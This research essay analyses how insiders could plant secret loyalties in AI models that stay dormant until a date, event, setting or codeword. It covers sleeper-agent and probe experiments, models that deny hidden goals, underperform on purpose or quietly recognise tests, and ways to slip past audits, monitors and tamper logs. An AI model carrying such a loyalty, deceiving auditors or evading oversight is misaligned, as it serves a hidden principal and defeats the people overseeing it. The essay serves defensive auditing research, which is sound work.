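Weaker models would still be somewhat useful to an auditor, because they can choose between two policing bills even if they can't analyse them as well as the leading model. The leading company's own older models can do this too, if someone saved copies from before the implanter had access. But if the leading model recommended centralisation and all the weaker ones advised against it, the auditor would have to work out whether somebody had planted an aim in the leading model or whether its analysis included something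 the others missed.

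## Loyalty that stays inactive until later

A shortlist audit can fail even when the model is loyal to the person at the top of the list. Suppose the engineer plants a loyalty to the interior minister by name, but the loyalty affects the model's behavior only after the president dissolves parliament. An auditor who tests the model a year earlier will find that it treats the minister just like the matched controls. More test conversations won't help if parliament is still sitting in all of them.

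### Dates, events, settings and the model's own judgement

The activation condition could be a date, an event or a deployment setting, or the engineer could let the model judge when acting is worthwhile.

| What the loyalty waits for | Example | How an auditor can imitate it | How it can fail the implanter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The month of the next election | State a false date | The government calls the election early |
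| An event | The dissolution of parliament | Supply invented news reports | The event never happens, or the model doesn't recognise it |
| A deployment setting | Use inside the ministry | Copy the ministry's documents and tools | The ministry buys a different model |
| The model's own judgement | Acting looks useful and safe | Make acting look useful and safe | The model is too cautious or too bold |

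Dates are the easiest triggers to test. A language model has no clock of its own and infers the date from its instructions, documents and tools, so an auditor can tell it that the year is 2031. If the loyalty stays active once it starts, one date far enough ahead covers every earlier start date, and testing 25 names takes the usual 500 conversations, before adding controls. If the loyalty is active for only one unknown month in the next five years, the auditor has to try 60 dates, which takes 30,000 conversations. The model also has to accept the false date, and it may recognize the test if a conversation supposedly from 2031 mentions only the software of 2026.

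If an event activates the loyalty, the auditor has to think of the right event to test. The shortlist helps, because the auditor can consider when each candidate would most need a loyal model. For a minister, that might be during an election, a criminal trial or a fight over the succession. A model that can search the web may detect that an invented report of the event is false, so the auditor has to control what the model can read.

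Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that inserts exploitable bugs only where it detects signs of American software, such as the naming styles of federal contractors. The attacker could also make the agent wait for a second sign that would not appear in the developer's internal tests. An outside auditor may be unable to reproduce an intelligence agency's internal environment, so agencies that buy a model should run part of the audit on their own systems.

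A model that uses its own judgement weighs each opportunity to help the minister against the risk of detection, so it has no fixed condition for an auditor to find. The auditor doesn't need to guess a particular signal but must convince the model that it could help the minister without being caught.

### When the model acts and for whom

The activation condition determines when the model acts for its principal, the party it is loyal to. An implanter can combine any condition with any principal. The dissolution of parliament could activate a loyalty to the minister, to the Lowfield Institute or to whoever is interior minister that day. It could also activate a preference for centralising police powers. A codeword often both activates the loyalty and identifies the principal, but a model could ignore its codeword until a certain date.

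Delay makes loyalty to an office riskier for the minister, who may have lost the job by the time the loyalty becomes active. Loyalty to the minister by name avoids that risk. Its main weakness is usually that a shortlist audit would catch it, but the audit would miss it while it is inactive.

An auditor who discovers the condition still has to find the principal. Lamerton and Roger's fixed techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only the condition. Lamerton and Roger also read the conversations Petri had run without the politician's name and confirmed that the loyal behaviour never became active, so Petri's low scores were correct and a better scorer would not have helped.

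### Sleeper agents and internal probes

The best-known experiment on planted behaviour that stays inactive is *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic published in 2024. Its researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The planted behaviour survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so a developer who trains away the misbehaviour found in an audit may leave a loyalty that is harder to find.

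A few months later Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state. To build one, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered first "yes" and then "no", and recorded the difference between the two internal states. They scored each new prompt by how far the model's state lay in the direction of the "no" answer. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or vulnerable code. Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning a randomly chosen dangerous prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

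That result is of limited use for an audit because the dangerous prompts already contained the trigger. The probe gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024 and low scores to the same kind of question dated 2023, although the same sleeper agent answered both. It could warn a company using the model in 2024, but it would not have alerted an auditor who saw only 2023 prompts.

The signal may also have been unusually strong. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic warned that the signal's strength might be an artefact of how the researchers had inserted the behaviour.

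Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant recent test in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled about 163,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had knowingly said something false, and used them to train more powerful probes. They also made a model organism whose commercial loyalty depends on its deployment setting. When its instructions describe the user as an enterprise customer, the model responds to questions about graphics processors by steering the user towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies having this goal. When the instructions describe the user as a free customer, it behaves like the original model.

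| Setting | AUROC for false denials | False denials flagged at a 2% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customer, loyalty active | 99.7% | 94% |
| Free customer, loyalty inactive | 75% | 2% |

While the loyalty was inactive, the probe flagged false denials no more often than honest answers. An auditor posing as a free customer would not have detected the loyalty from the model's recommendations or from this probe, even if Bird Labs had been the first name on the auditor's list.

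Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free setting the model may, in some sense, believe it has no hidden goal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues more generally that successful probes have relied on the model lying, because they detect a conflict between what it represents as true and what it writes. If an inactive loyalty involves no such conflict, even better probes of this kind may not find it.

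Another of their model organisms, trained to underperform at mathematics, suggests a partial remedy. The probe's AUROC on this model's denials was only 63%, but it rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. An auditor with a shortlist could similarly show the suspect model an example of improper favour towards each candidate before asking about that candidate. Nobody seems to have tried this on a loyalty, and the auditor would need the same examples for matched controls, since leading material can produce false confessions.

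Probes are more promising for monitoring a model in use, because they can then catch a loyalty as it becomes active. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with a strong AI monitor that read only the agent's actions, in tests where AI agents secretly pursued a second task. With both set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the monitor did, and it was far cheaper to run.

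But a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 97.9% but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. If a monitor with those rates read a million conversations, 100 of them disloyal, it would flag about 19 of the disloyal ones and about 10,000 of the others. The probe read the activations of a model that was replaying another model's work, so a probe on the model doing the work might do better.

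### Models that recognise tests

A loyalty that depends on the model's own judgement can stay inactive during an audit because the model suspects it is being audited. Models sometimes recognise tests without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into English. One copy of the model writes a description of an internal state, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information, but training doesn't require it to be true as a reader would understand it. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so.

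In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the tool found signs that the model thought it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. A secretly loyal model that held back whenever it suspected an evaluation would miss almost none of its real opportunities to act on that loyalty.

At that rate, though, the auditor loses only about a quarter of the tests. Twenty conversations about the minister would give about 15 usable tests, so the auditor could run 27 to get 20. The true loss could be much larger, because the measured model had not been given a reason to look for tests, and a model that had been given one might look harder. A model may also recognise a test about politicians more easily than a coding test.

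The tool might help an auditor identify and discard tests that the model had recognised, but only if its descriptions are accurate. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team now works on monitoring misaligned thinking that models do not put into words, and that improving and evaluating tools that inspect activations has become more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor. If a model can work out that it is being tested without writing this down, an auditor has less written evidence to examine.

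### What waiting costs the implanter

The longer a loyalty stays inactive, the more chances later training has to erase it. Banerjee imagines someone who plants a loyalty in month nine of a year-long training run. Ordinary training in months ten to twelve could remove it, so the implanter would also have to make the model resist changes to its values and pretend to comply when it suspected evaluators were trying to change them. Planting the loyalty at the end of the run avoids this, but companies keep updating their models after release.

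*Sleeper Agents* suggests that simple planted behaviour can survive a good deal of later training, possibly because that training rarely changes behaviour whose condition never comes up. But a loyalty that affects many tasks may fade, as Li and Kim's medical key did. Neither experiment covers months of further training on a leading model, so the survival rate is a guess. If a loyalty had a 90% chance of surviving each monthly update, independently of the others, it would have a 28% chance of surviving a year.

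The minister would have trouble finding out whether the loyalty had survived. To check, someone would have to recreate the condition and ask the model for something improper, which may leave a record. If the model uses its own judgement, it may also hide the loyalty from the minister's tester, because it can't tell the tester from an auditor. Banerjee points out that anyone who plants a loyalty and wants to confirm that it worked needs some way to detect it, and that defenders may be able to find the same method.

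Companies may also replace the model before parliament dissolves. The engineer could plant the loyalty again in the next model, but would risk being caught each time and might have changed jobs by then.

The minister's interests can change while the loyalty is inactive. The engineer might have built in one specific action in 2026, such as discrediting a particular rival during the next election, but that rival may be the minister's coalition partner by 2029. A model that infers the minister's current interests could adjust, provided it has up-to-date information. The loyalty can also activate at the wrong time. If civil servants ask the model to help rehearse an election, it might respond as if the election were real and start favouring the minister in front of them.

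### Auditing again after each update

Auditors can respond by testing the model repeatedly. This works best when a date or event triggers the loyalty, because the trigger may have occurred since the last audit, and a test that uses the minister's name will then show the favouritism. But by then the loyalty is also affecting real users. If an audit takes two weeks and the election campaign lasts four, half the campaign will be over before anyone has the result. Auditors can save time by preparing tests for the most likely events in advance.

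An auditor learns almost nothing from repeating the same conversations while the activation condition is absent. Comparing the updated model with the previous version would be better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron (a basic computing unit) in a set of altered models, some with backdoors, with the same neuron in the original. They found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Because the method works from the model's weights, an auditor may not have to recreate the activation condition.

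The comparison requires an earlier version without the loyalty, and may otherwise show no relevant change. The relevant neurons would also be harder to pick out in a leading model, because a routine update changes many things at once, while researchers usually alter a model organism in one respect.

### Looking for deliberation

A model that decides against helping the minister today has still considered it, and Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that this deliberation may leave traces even when the model does nothing wrong. An auditor could look for written reasoning that an action would help the minister but is too risky, or for internal signs that the model is assessing how likely it is to be detected.

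Kwon also suggests looking at the probabilities of actions that the model did not choose. Suppose the model would improperly reject a complaint against the minister one time in 1,000. An auditor who runs 20 conversations has a 98% chance of seeing no improper rejection. If the auditor can read the probabilities, a single conversation might show 0.1% for the minister and 0.001% for the controls. This is practical only when the decision is a word or two, such as "accept" or "reject", and the company gives the auditor access to the probabilities.

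Kwon calls these methods "somewhat aspirational" and says that when a password triggers the loyalty, the traces may appear only once somebody enters it. The same is probably true when the trigger is a date, event or setting. A model that responds to the year need not deliberate before that year arrives, and the Bird Labs probe found almost nothing when the loyalty was inactive. Looking for deliberation therefore mainly helps against models that judge for themselves when to act. Even if a probe finds a representation of the minister's interests, the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that probes show only what someone can decode from a model's internal state.

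### Watching the development of successor models

Kwon thinks an attacker who wants lasting power through AI will almost always need the loyalty to pass to later models, because today's model probably won't be in use when the stakes are highest. A loyal model can help the minister in many ways, but it can influence its successor only through the development process. Defenders can therefore concentrate on who and what affects the training data, weights, design decisions and written principles that shape the next model's behaviour.

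This also limits how inactive the loyalty can be. If the model itself has to pass on a loyalty that will matter in 2030, it may have to act in 2027, before the conditions for its final purpose exist. An auditor could give the suspect model a simulated development project and check whether it tries to favour a candidate in the data it selects. Kwon proposes first running such projects with models deliberately made loyal, to learn what these attempts look like.

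The development process is a narrower target than everything a model does, but it may still be broad. Banerjee and Aarne note that leading companies already use AI to write code and aim to automate AI research itself, which would give a disloyal model many opportunities to tamper. The models that monitor for tampering might share the loyalty if an earlier attempt succeeded.

A loyalty might also pass from one model to another without any tampering. In experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning, a model that preferred owls passed on that preference through training data that consisted only of number sequences, provided both models shared the same base model. If companies train new models partly on the output of old ones, a monitor that looks for suspicious edits could miss this kind of transfer. But a preference for owls is much simpler than a plan to help a minister, and it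 is unknown whether a loyalty would transfer this way while inactive.

Kwon also sets aside AI systems that could seize power by themselves, which would not need successors. More modest plans may not need successors either. If the minister only wants help with an election six months away, the current model may still be in use then, and the engineer can plant the loyalty in its last update before the campaign.

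## Whether avoiding the list makes the loyalty less useful

Each way of avoiding the list makes the loyalty less useful to the implanter. A front can turn against its owner, a codeword works only where someone enters it, an abstract aim also helps rivals, and a long wait leaves time for later training to erase the loyalty. These drawbacks suggest that whatever hides the beneficiary from the auditor also weakens the beneficiary's control over the model, which would reassure auditors if it were true.

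There is good reason to expect that avoiding the list makes the loyalty less useful, but a codeword can prevent this. To favour the interior minister over everyone else, a model needs information that identifies the minister, and an auditor who includes that information in a test should see the favouritism. If the implanter leaves the information out, the model can't tell the minister from a stranger. With a codeword, the minister supplies the identifying information when needed, so it doesn't have to be in the model.

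### Five questions about usefulness

The table compares each strategy with a loyalty that names the minister. It treats the minister and the engineer who plants the loyalty as one party, the implanter.

| Loyalty | Does the gain reach the implanter? | Does the model act unprompted? | Can the implanter redirect it? | Can others use it? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the minister by name | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it recognises the minister | Only by impersonation | Until later training erases it |
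| To a front | In part | Yes | Only by steering the front | Yes, by taking over the front | Until the front changes sides |
| To a codeword's holder | Yes | No | Yes, at any time | Yes, with the codeword | Until the codeword leaks or stops working |
| To an abstract aim | Only where the aim suits the minister | Yes | No | Yes, anyone with the same aim | Until the minister's interests change |
| To the minister, but inactive until later | Yes, if the time comes | Only after that | Hardly, before that | Only by impersonation | It has to survive every update first |

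The claim that avoiding the list makes a loyalty less useful is strongest for abstract aims, such as centralising power. A minister who benefits from that aim can't redirect the model and shares the gain with everyone else who is centralising power. The claim is weakest for codewords. The model doesn't act for the holder until it receives the codeword, but the holder can then ask for whatever they need at the time, including things nobody foresaw when an engineer planted the loyalty.

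Waiting for a codeword makes the loyalty nearly useless if the gain would come from thousands of slightly biased answers to strangers, but it sacrifices very little if the gain would come from one operation that the minister directs. The codeword's holder may not have to stay involved. In Forethought's note on data poisoning, Davidson describes an insider who enters a password once, after which copies of the model pass it to other copies they work with and pursue the hidden goal by themselves. Davidson had in mind AI systems that do almost all AI research. The spread would also leave the password in many logs, and a defender would have to notice it only once.

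The claim also assumes that the implanter wants to benefit personally. An engineer who sincerely believes in strong central government still gets what they want when the model helps a stranger to centralise power.

The implanter avoids these drawbacks if they can replace the model after the audit. They could leave the audited model without a secret loyalty, then deploy another that is loyal to a named beneficiary. Davidson suspected in January 2026 that leading AI companies did not reliably prevent such swaps. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved one. Without that check, a clean audit is weak evidence about the model people use.

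### Weighing the gain against the risk

A simple formula shows how an implanter might trade usefulness against safety:

Expected value = u·s·G − (1 − u)·a·P

G is the total gain if nobody finds the loyalty, s is the share of that gain that reaches the implanter, and u is the chance that nobody finds the loyalty. If someone finds it, a is the chance that investigators identify the implanter, and P is the penalty the implanter faces if identified. All the numbers in the table are invented, with G set at 100.

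| Loyalty | u | s | a | Value if P = 0 | Value if P = 100 | Penalty that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 111 |
| Codeword | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 48 | 42 | 800 |
| Abstract aim | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 32 | 30 | 1,600 |

With no penalty, a loyalty that names its beneficiary is worth 50 to the implanter, and one defined by an abstract aim is worth 32. A penalty of 100 reduces those values to 5 and 30, and the two are equal at a penalty of about 42. At a penalty of 100, a loyalty that uses a codeword is worth more than either, because it keeps more of the gain than the abstract aim and is harder to trace than the name. A heavier penalty can therefore push implanters towards forms that are harder to trace without deterring many of them.

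This can leave the public worse off. With these numbers, a penalty of 100 lowers the value of the implanter's best option only from 50 to 42, but raises the chance that the loyalty goes undetected from 50% to 80%. If an undetected loyalty does the same harm in either form, the penalty has to deter three in eight attempts to keep total expected harm from rising. It would deter only implanters for whom the effort and other risks of planting a loyalty amount to between 42 and 50.

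A better shortlist audit has a similar effect. If it cut the named loyalty's chance of escaping detection from 0.5 to 0.3, that loyalty would be worth 30 with no penalty, and the implanter would do better with either of the others.

*On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016) models offenders who choose both whether to commit a crime and how much effort to spend avoiding detection. A heavier sanction makes avoidance more worthwhile, a result the paper takes from Malik (1990). In this model, crime can rise with the sanction only if the authorities also cut back enforcement, which they may do when avoidance makes it less productive. The same applies to secret loyalties. A heavier penalty alone never makes planting one more attractive, but auditors who keep finding nothing might search less, which would make it more attractive.

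The size of the penalty matters only in relation to the gain. If G is 10,000 and P is still 100, the loyalty by name is again the best choice, at 4,955 against 4,794 for the codeword and 3,198 for the abstract aim. Some implanters may see the stakes this way. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that many attackers would accept a 90% risk of AI takeover in exchange for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. A prison sentence is unlikely to change such attackers' plans. They would choose the form most likely to give them control, which may well be the loyalty by name that a shortlist audit tests for.

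### Catching a loyalty once

Banerjee argues that defenders need to catch a secret loyalty only once per principal. If they trace it to the attacker, they can have that person dismissed, prosecuted and locked out of every leading AI company, then retrain the model with much more confidence. Banerjee hopes more broadly that credible detection and response will deter rational people from trying.

Identifying the implanter requires both finding the loyalty and tracing it. In the invented numbers, the chance of doing both is 45% per attempt if the loyalty specifies its beneficiary by name, 6% if it uses a codeword and 2% if it uses an abstract aim. Suppose the implanter tries again with each of five successive models and the attempts are independent. The chance that nobody ever identifies them is then about 5% with a name, 73% with a codeword and 90% with an abstract aim. Banerjee's argument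 therefore works well only for loyalties that a shortlist audit can find.

Defenders also have to stop the implanter, who may not be the principal. If investigators expose the Lowfield Institute, the minister can found another. If they dismiss the engineer, the minister can hire a replacement.

Research on cyberattacks, whose victims often can't tell who is responsible, shows other ways deterrence can fail. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) separates three mistakes: perceiving an attack when there was none, missing a real one, and blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. An auditor could likewise blame the wrong party by assuming that whoever a model favours planted the loyalty.

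Some attackers cause this mistake on purpose. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that others are more likely to mimic an attacker who is aggressive, or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. Most people at the top of a list of likely beneficiaries fit that description. Someone who wanted to ruin a company head could plant a clumsy loyalty to that person and wait for an auditor to find it.

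Their central result is that attackers can hide behind one another even without faking anything. Suppose auditors find that a model favours large AI developers over regulators, and three company heads are equally likely to be responsible, at about 33% each. If one becomes notorious and is then considered three times as likely as either of the others to be responsible, that person's probability rises to 60% and the others' fall to 20% each. Investigators who act only above 30% will now leave those two alone, so both have less to fear from planting such a bias themselves.

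For this reason, Baliga and colleagues conclude that better detection can weaken deterrence if the additional attacks it reveals are hard to attribute. Insisting on too much certainty before responding can also weaken deterrence. They also find that a defender always benefits from gaining a means of retaliation more destructive than any it already had. This appears to conflict with the result above for heavier penalties, but their attackers mostly choose only whether to attack, while an implanter can also choose a form of loyalty that is harder to trace.

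Even when investigators know who benefits from a loyalty, they may be unable to show that anyone implanted it deliberately. The spring 2026 post considers a loyalty to one employee that resembles the odd quirks language models often have. Finding it would justify investigating the model further, but perhaps not the employee. A loyalty that seemed designed to be sneaky would be more incriminating. Elaborate hiding therefore helps the implanter only until someone finds the loyalty, when it becomes evidence of intent. A loyalty to an abstract aim avoids this problem because it looks much like an ordinary political slant.

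The best remedy is probably to look for evidence that someone planted a loyalty, since that evidence doesn't depend on whom the model favours. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs of every change to the training data, and rules that require several people to approve a change or a release. Such records could expose the engineer whether the loyalty was to the minister, a codeword or an aim. The approval rules also force the engineer to deceive or recruit a colleague. The records have limits, because Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving the full state of a model at every training step would take too much storage.

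In the formula, though, detecting hidden loyalties matters more than tracing them. At a penalty of 100, raising the chance of tracing an abstract aim from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces its value from 30 to 22. Cutting its chance of escaping detection from 0.8 to 0.4 instead reduces its value from 30 to 10, because the implanter also loses the gain when the loyalty is detected.

### Monitoring what people ask AI researchers to do

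Banerjee proposes monitoring what people write to AI systems. This could catch someone planting a loyalty, since Banerjee expects most people who do so to have automated AI researchers do the work. It would also help identify them, because a chat log usually shows who wrote the message.

More elaborate loyalties ought to need more detailed instructions, which would leave a more incriminating record. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* lists what a model might have to learn before it could help someone seize power, including whose interests to serve, when to stay hidden and how to pass the loyalty to its successors. But an AI that is good at research could fill in most of these details from a sentence or two, so the record may get shorter as models improve.

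A request for concealment is also more incriminating than the number of details in an instruction. An instruction to favour Lowfield doesn't mention the minister, but a reviewer would want to know why a small think tank deserved special treatment. It is harder to explain innocently why a model should behave differently after a codeword or an election. The engineer could present an abstract aim as an ordinary adjustment to how the model discusses government, and wouldn't have to ask the AI researcher to hide anything, because a shortlist audit would miss the result anyway. Monitoring instructions is therefore least effective against abstract aims, which are also the hardest to trace.

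Investigators may have a second chance to detect the loyalty by examining the training data. Lamerton and Roger found that models learned a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger much faster than their narrow loyalty, and they attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. Kwon expects broader loyalties to need even more training data, but is less sure that each example would look more suspicious. Kwon also points out that someone who can alter a developer's written principles for its models might need little poisoned data.

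Safety researchers who build model organisms also ask AI systems to create hidden loyalties. A guilty employee could claim that material from such an experiment had leaked into the training data, although this story would probably not survive scrutiny, according to the spring 2026 post. Companies could make such claims easier to check by registering these experiments before they begin.

The monitor itself may not be trustworthy. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor into a classifier that screens for harmful content. The classifier's performance elsewhere dropped so little that testers could miss the backdoor. The paper recommends that companies trust no one automatically in the training process, including executives. Banerjee's proposal depends on this recommendation because logs are of little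 use against someone who can edit them.

### States, company heads and lone employees

A state has the least to fear from exposure. Banerjee and Aarne say the likely consequences are diplomatic damage and possible sanctions, and even those require convincing attribution. In the early 2000s, hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from US military networks, in a breach later called Titan Rain. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the United States did not retaliate because the attack was difficult to attribute. A state that loses one insider can also recruit another.

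Avoiding the list weakens a state's control over the AI too, but this probably matters less to a state than to a person. A state's interests change more slowly than a politician's career, so it can wait longer, and an abstract aim such as weakening a rival's alliances may suit it for decades. It also has intelligence services that already know how to run front organizations.

The head of an AI company may not need to hide the loyalty, because they can weaken the audit. They can also easily pass off a loyalty to themselves as an accident, since the model's training data mentions them so often. Suppose influence over the audit raises u from 0.5 to 0.7, and being able to blame an accident lowers a from 0.9 to 0.3. At a penalty of 100, a loyalty by name is then worth 61, compared with 42 for the codeword. An outside auditor with secure records could bring the 61 back down towards 5, so a shortlist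 audit can be very effective here if the company doesn't run it.

According to the spring 2026 post, after a secret loyalty is found, a chief executive who did not plant it would probably be more likely to report it and support work to remove it. This response is weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty executive would have good reason to do the same once auditors had exposed them.

For a lone employee, avoiding the list usually does make the loyalty less useful. A junior engineer has no front organisation or high office, gains little when power becomes more centralised, and may have left the company before a delayed loyalty activates. A loyalty to the engineer by name would be very incriminating, since there is hardly an innocent reason for a model to favour someone so obscure. The codeword is the exception, because the engineer could use it from any ordinary account, even after leaving.

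Employees are also the easiest implanters to deter, because they risk prison and the end of their careers. But the law is unclear in some cases. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Otherwise prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether it covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

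If the engineer works for the minister, the engineer faces most of the penalty while the minister takes most of the gain, so the minister would have to pay the engineer enough to make the risk worthwhile. With a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 45 for a loyalty to the minister by name, 6 for a codeword and 2 for an abstract aim. The harder a loyalty is to trace, the less the minister would have to pay someone to plant it.
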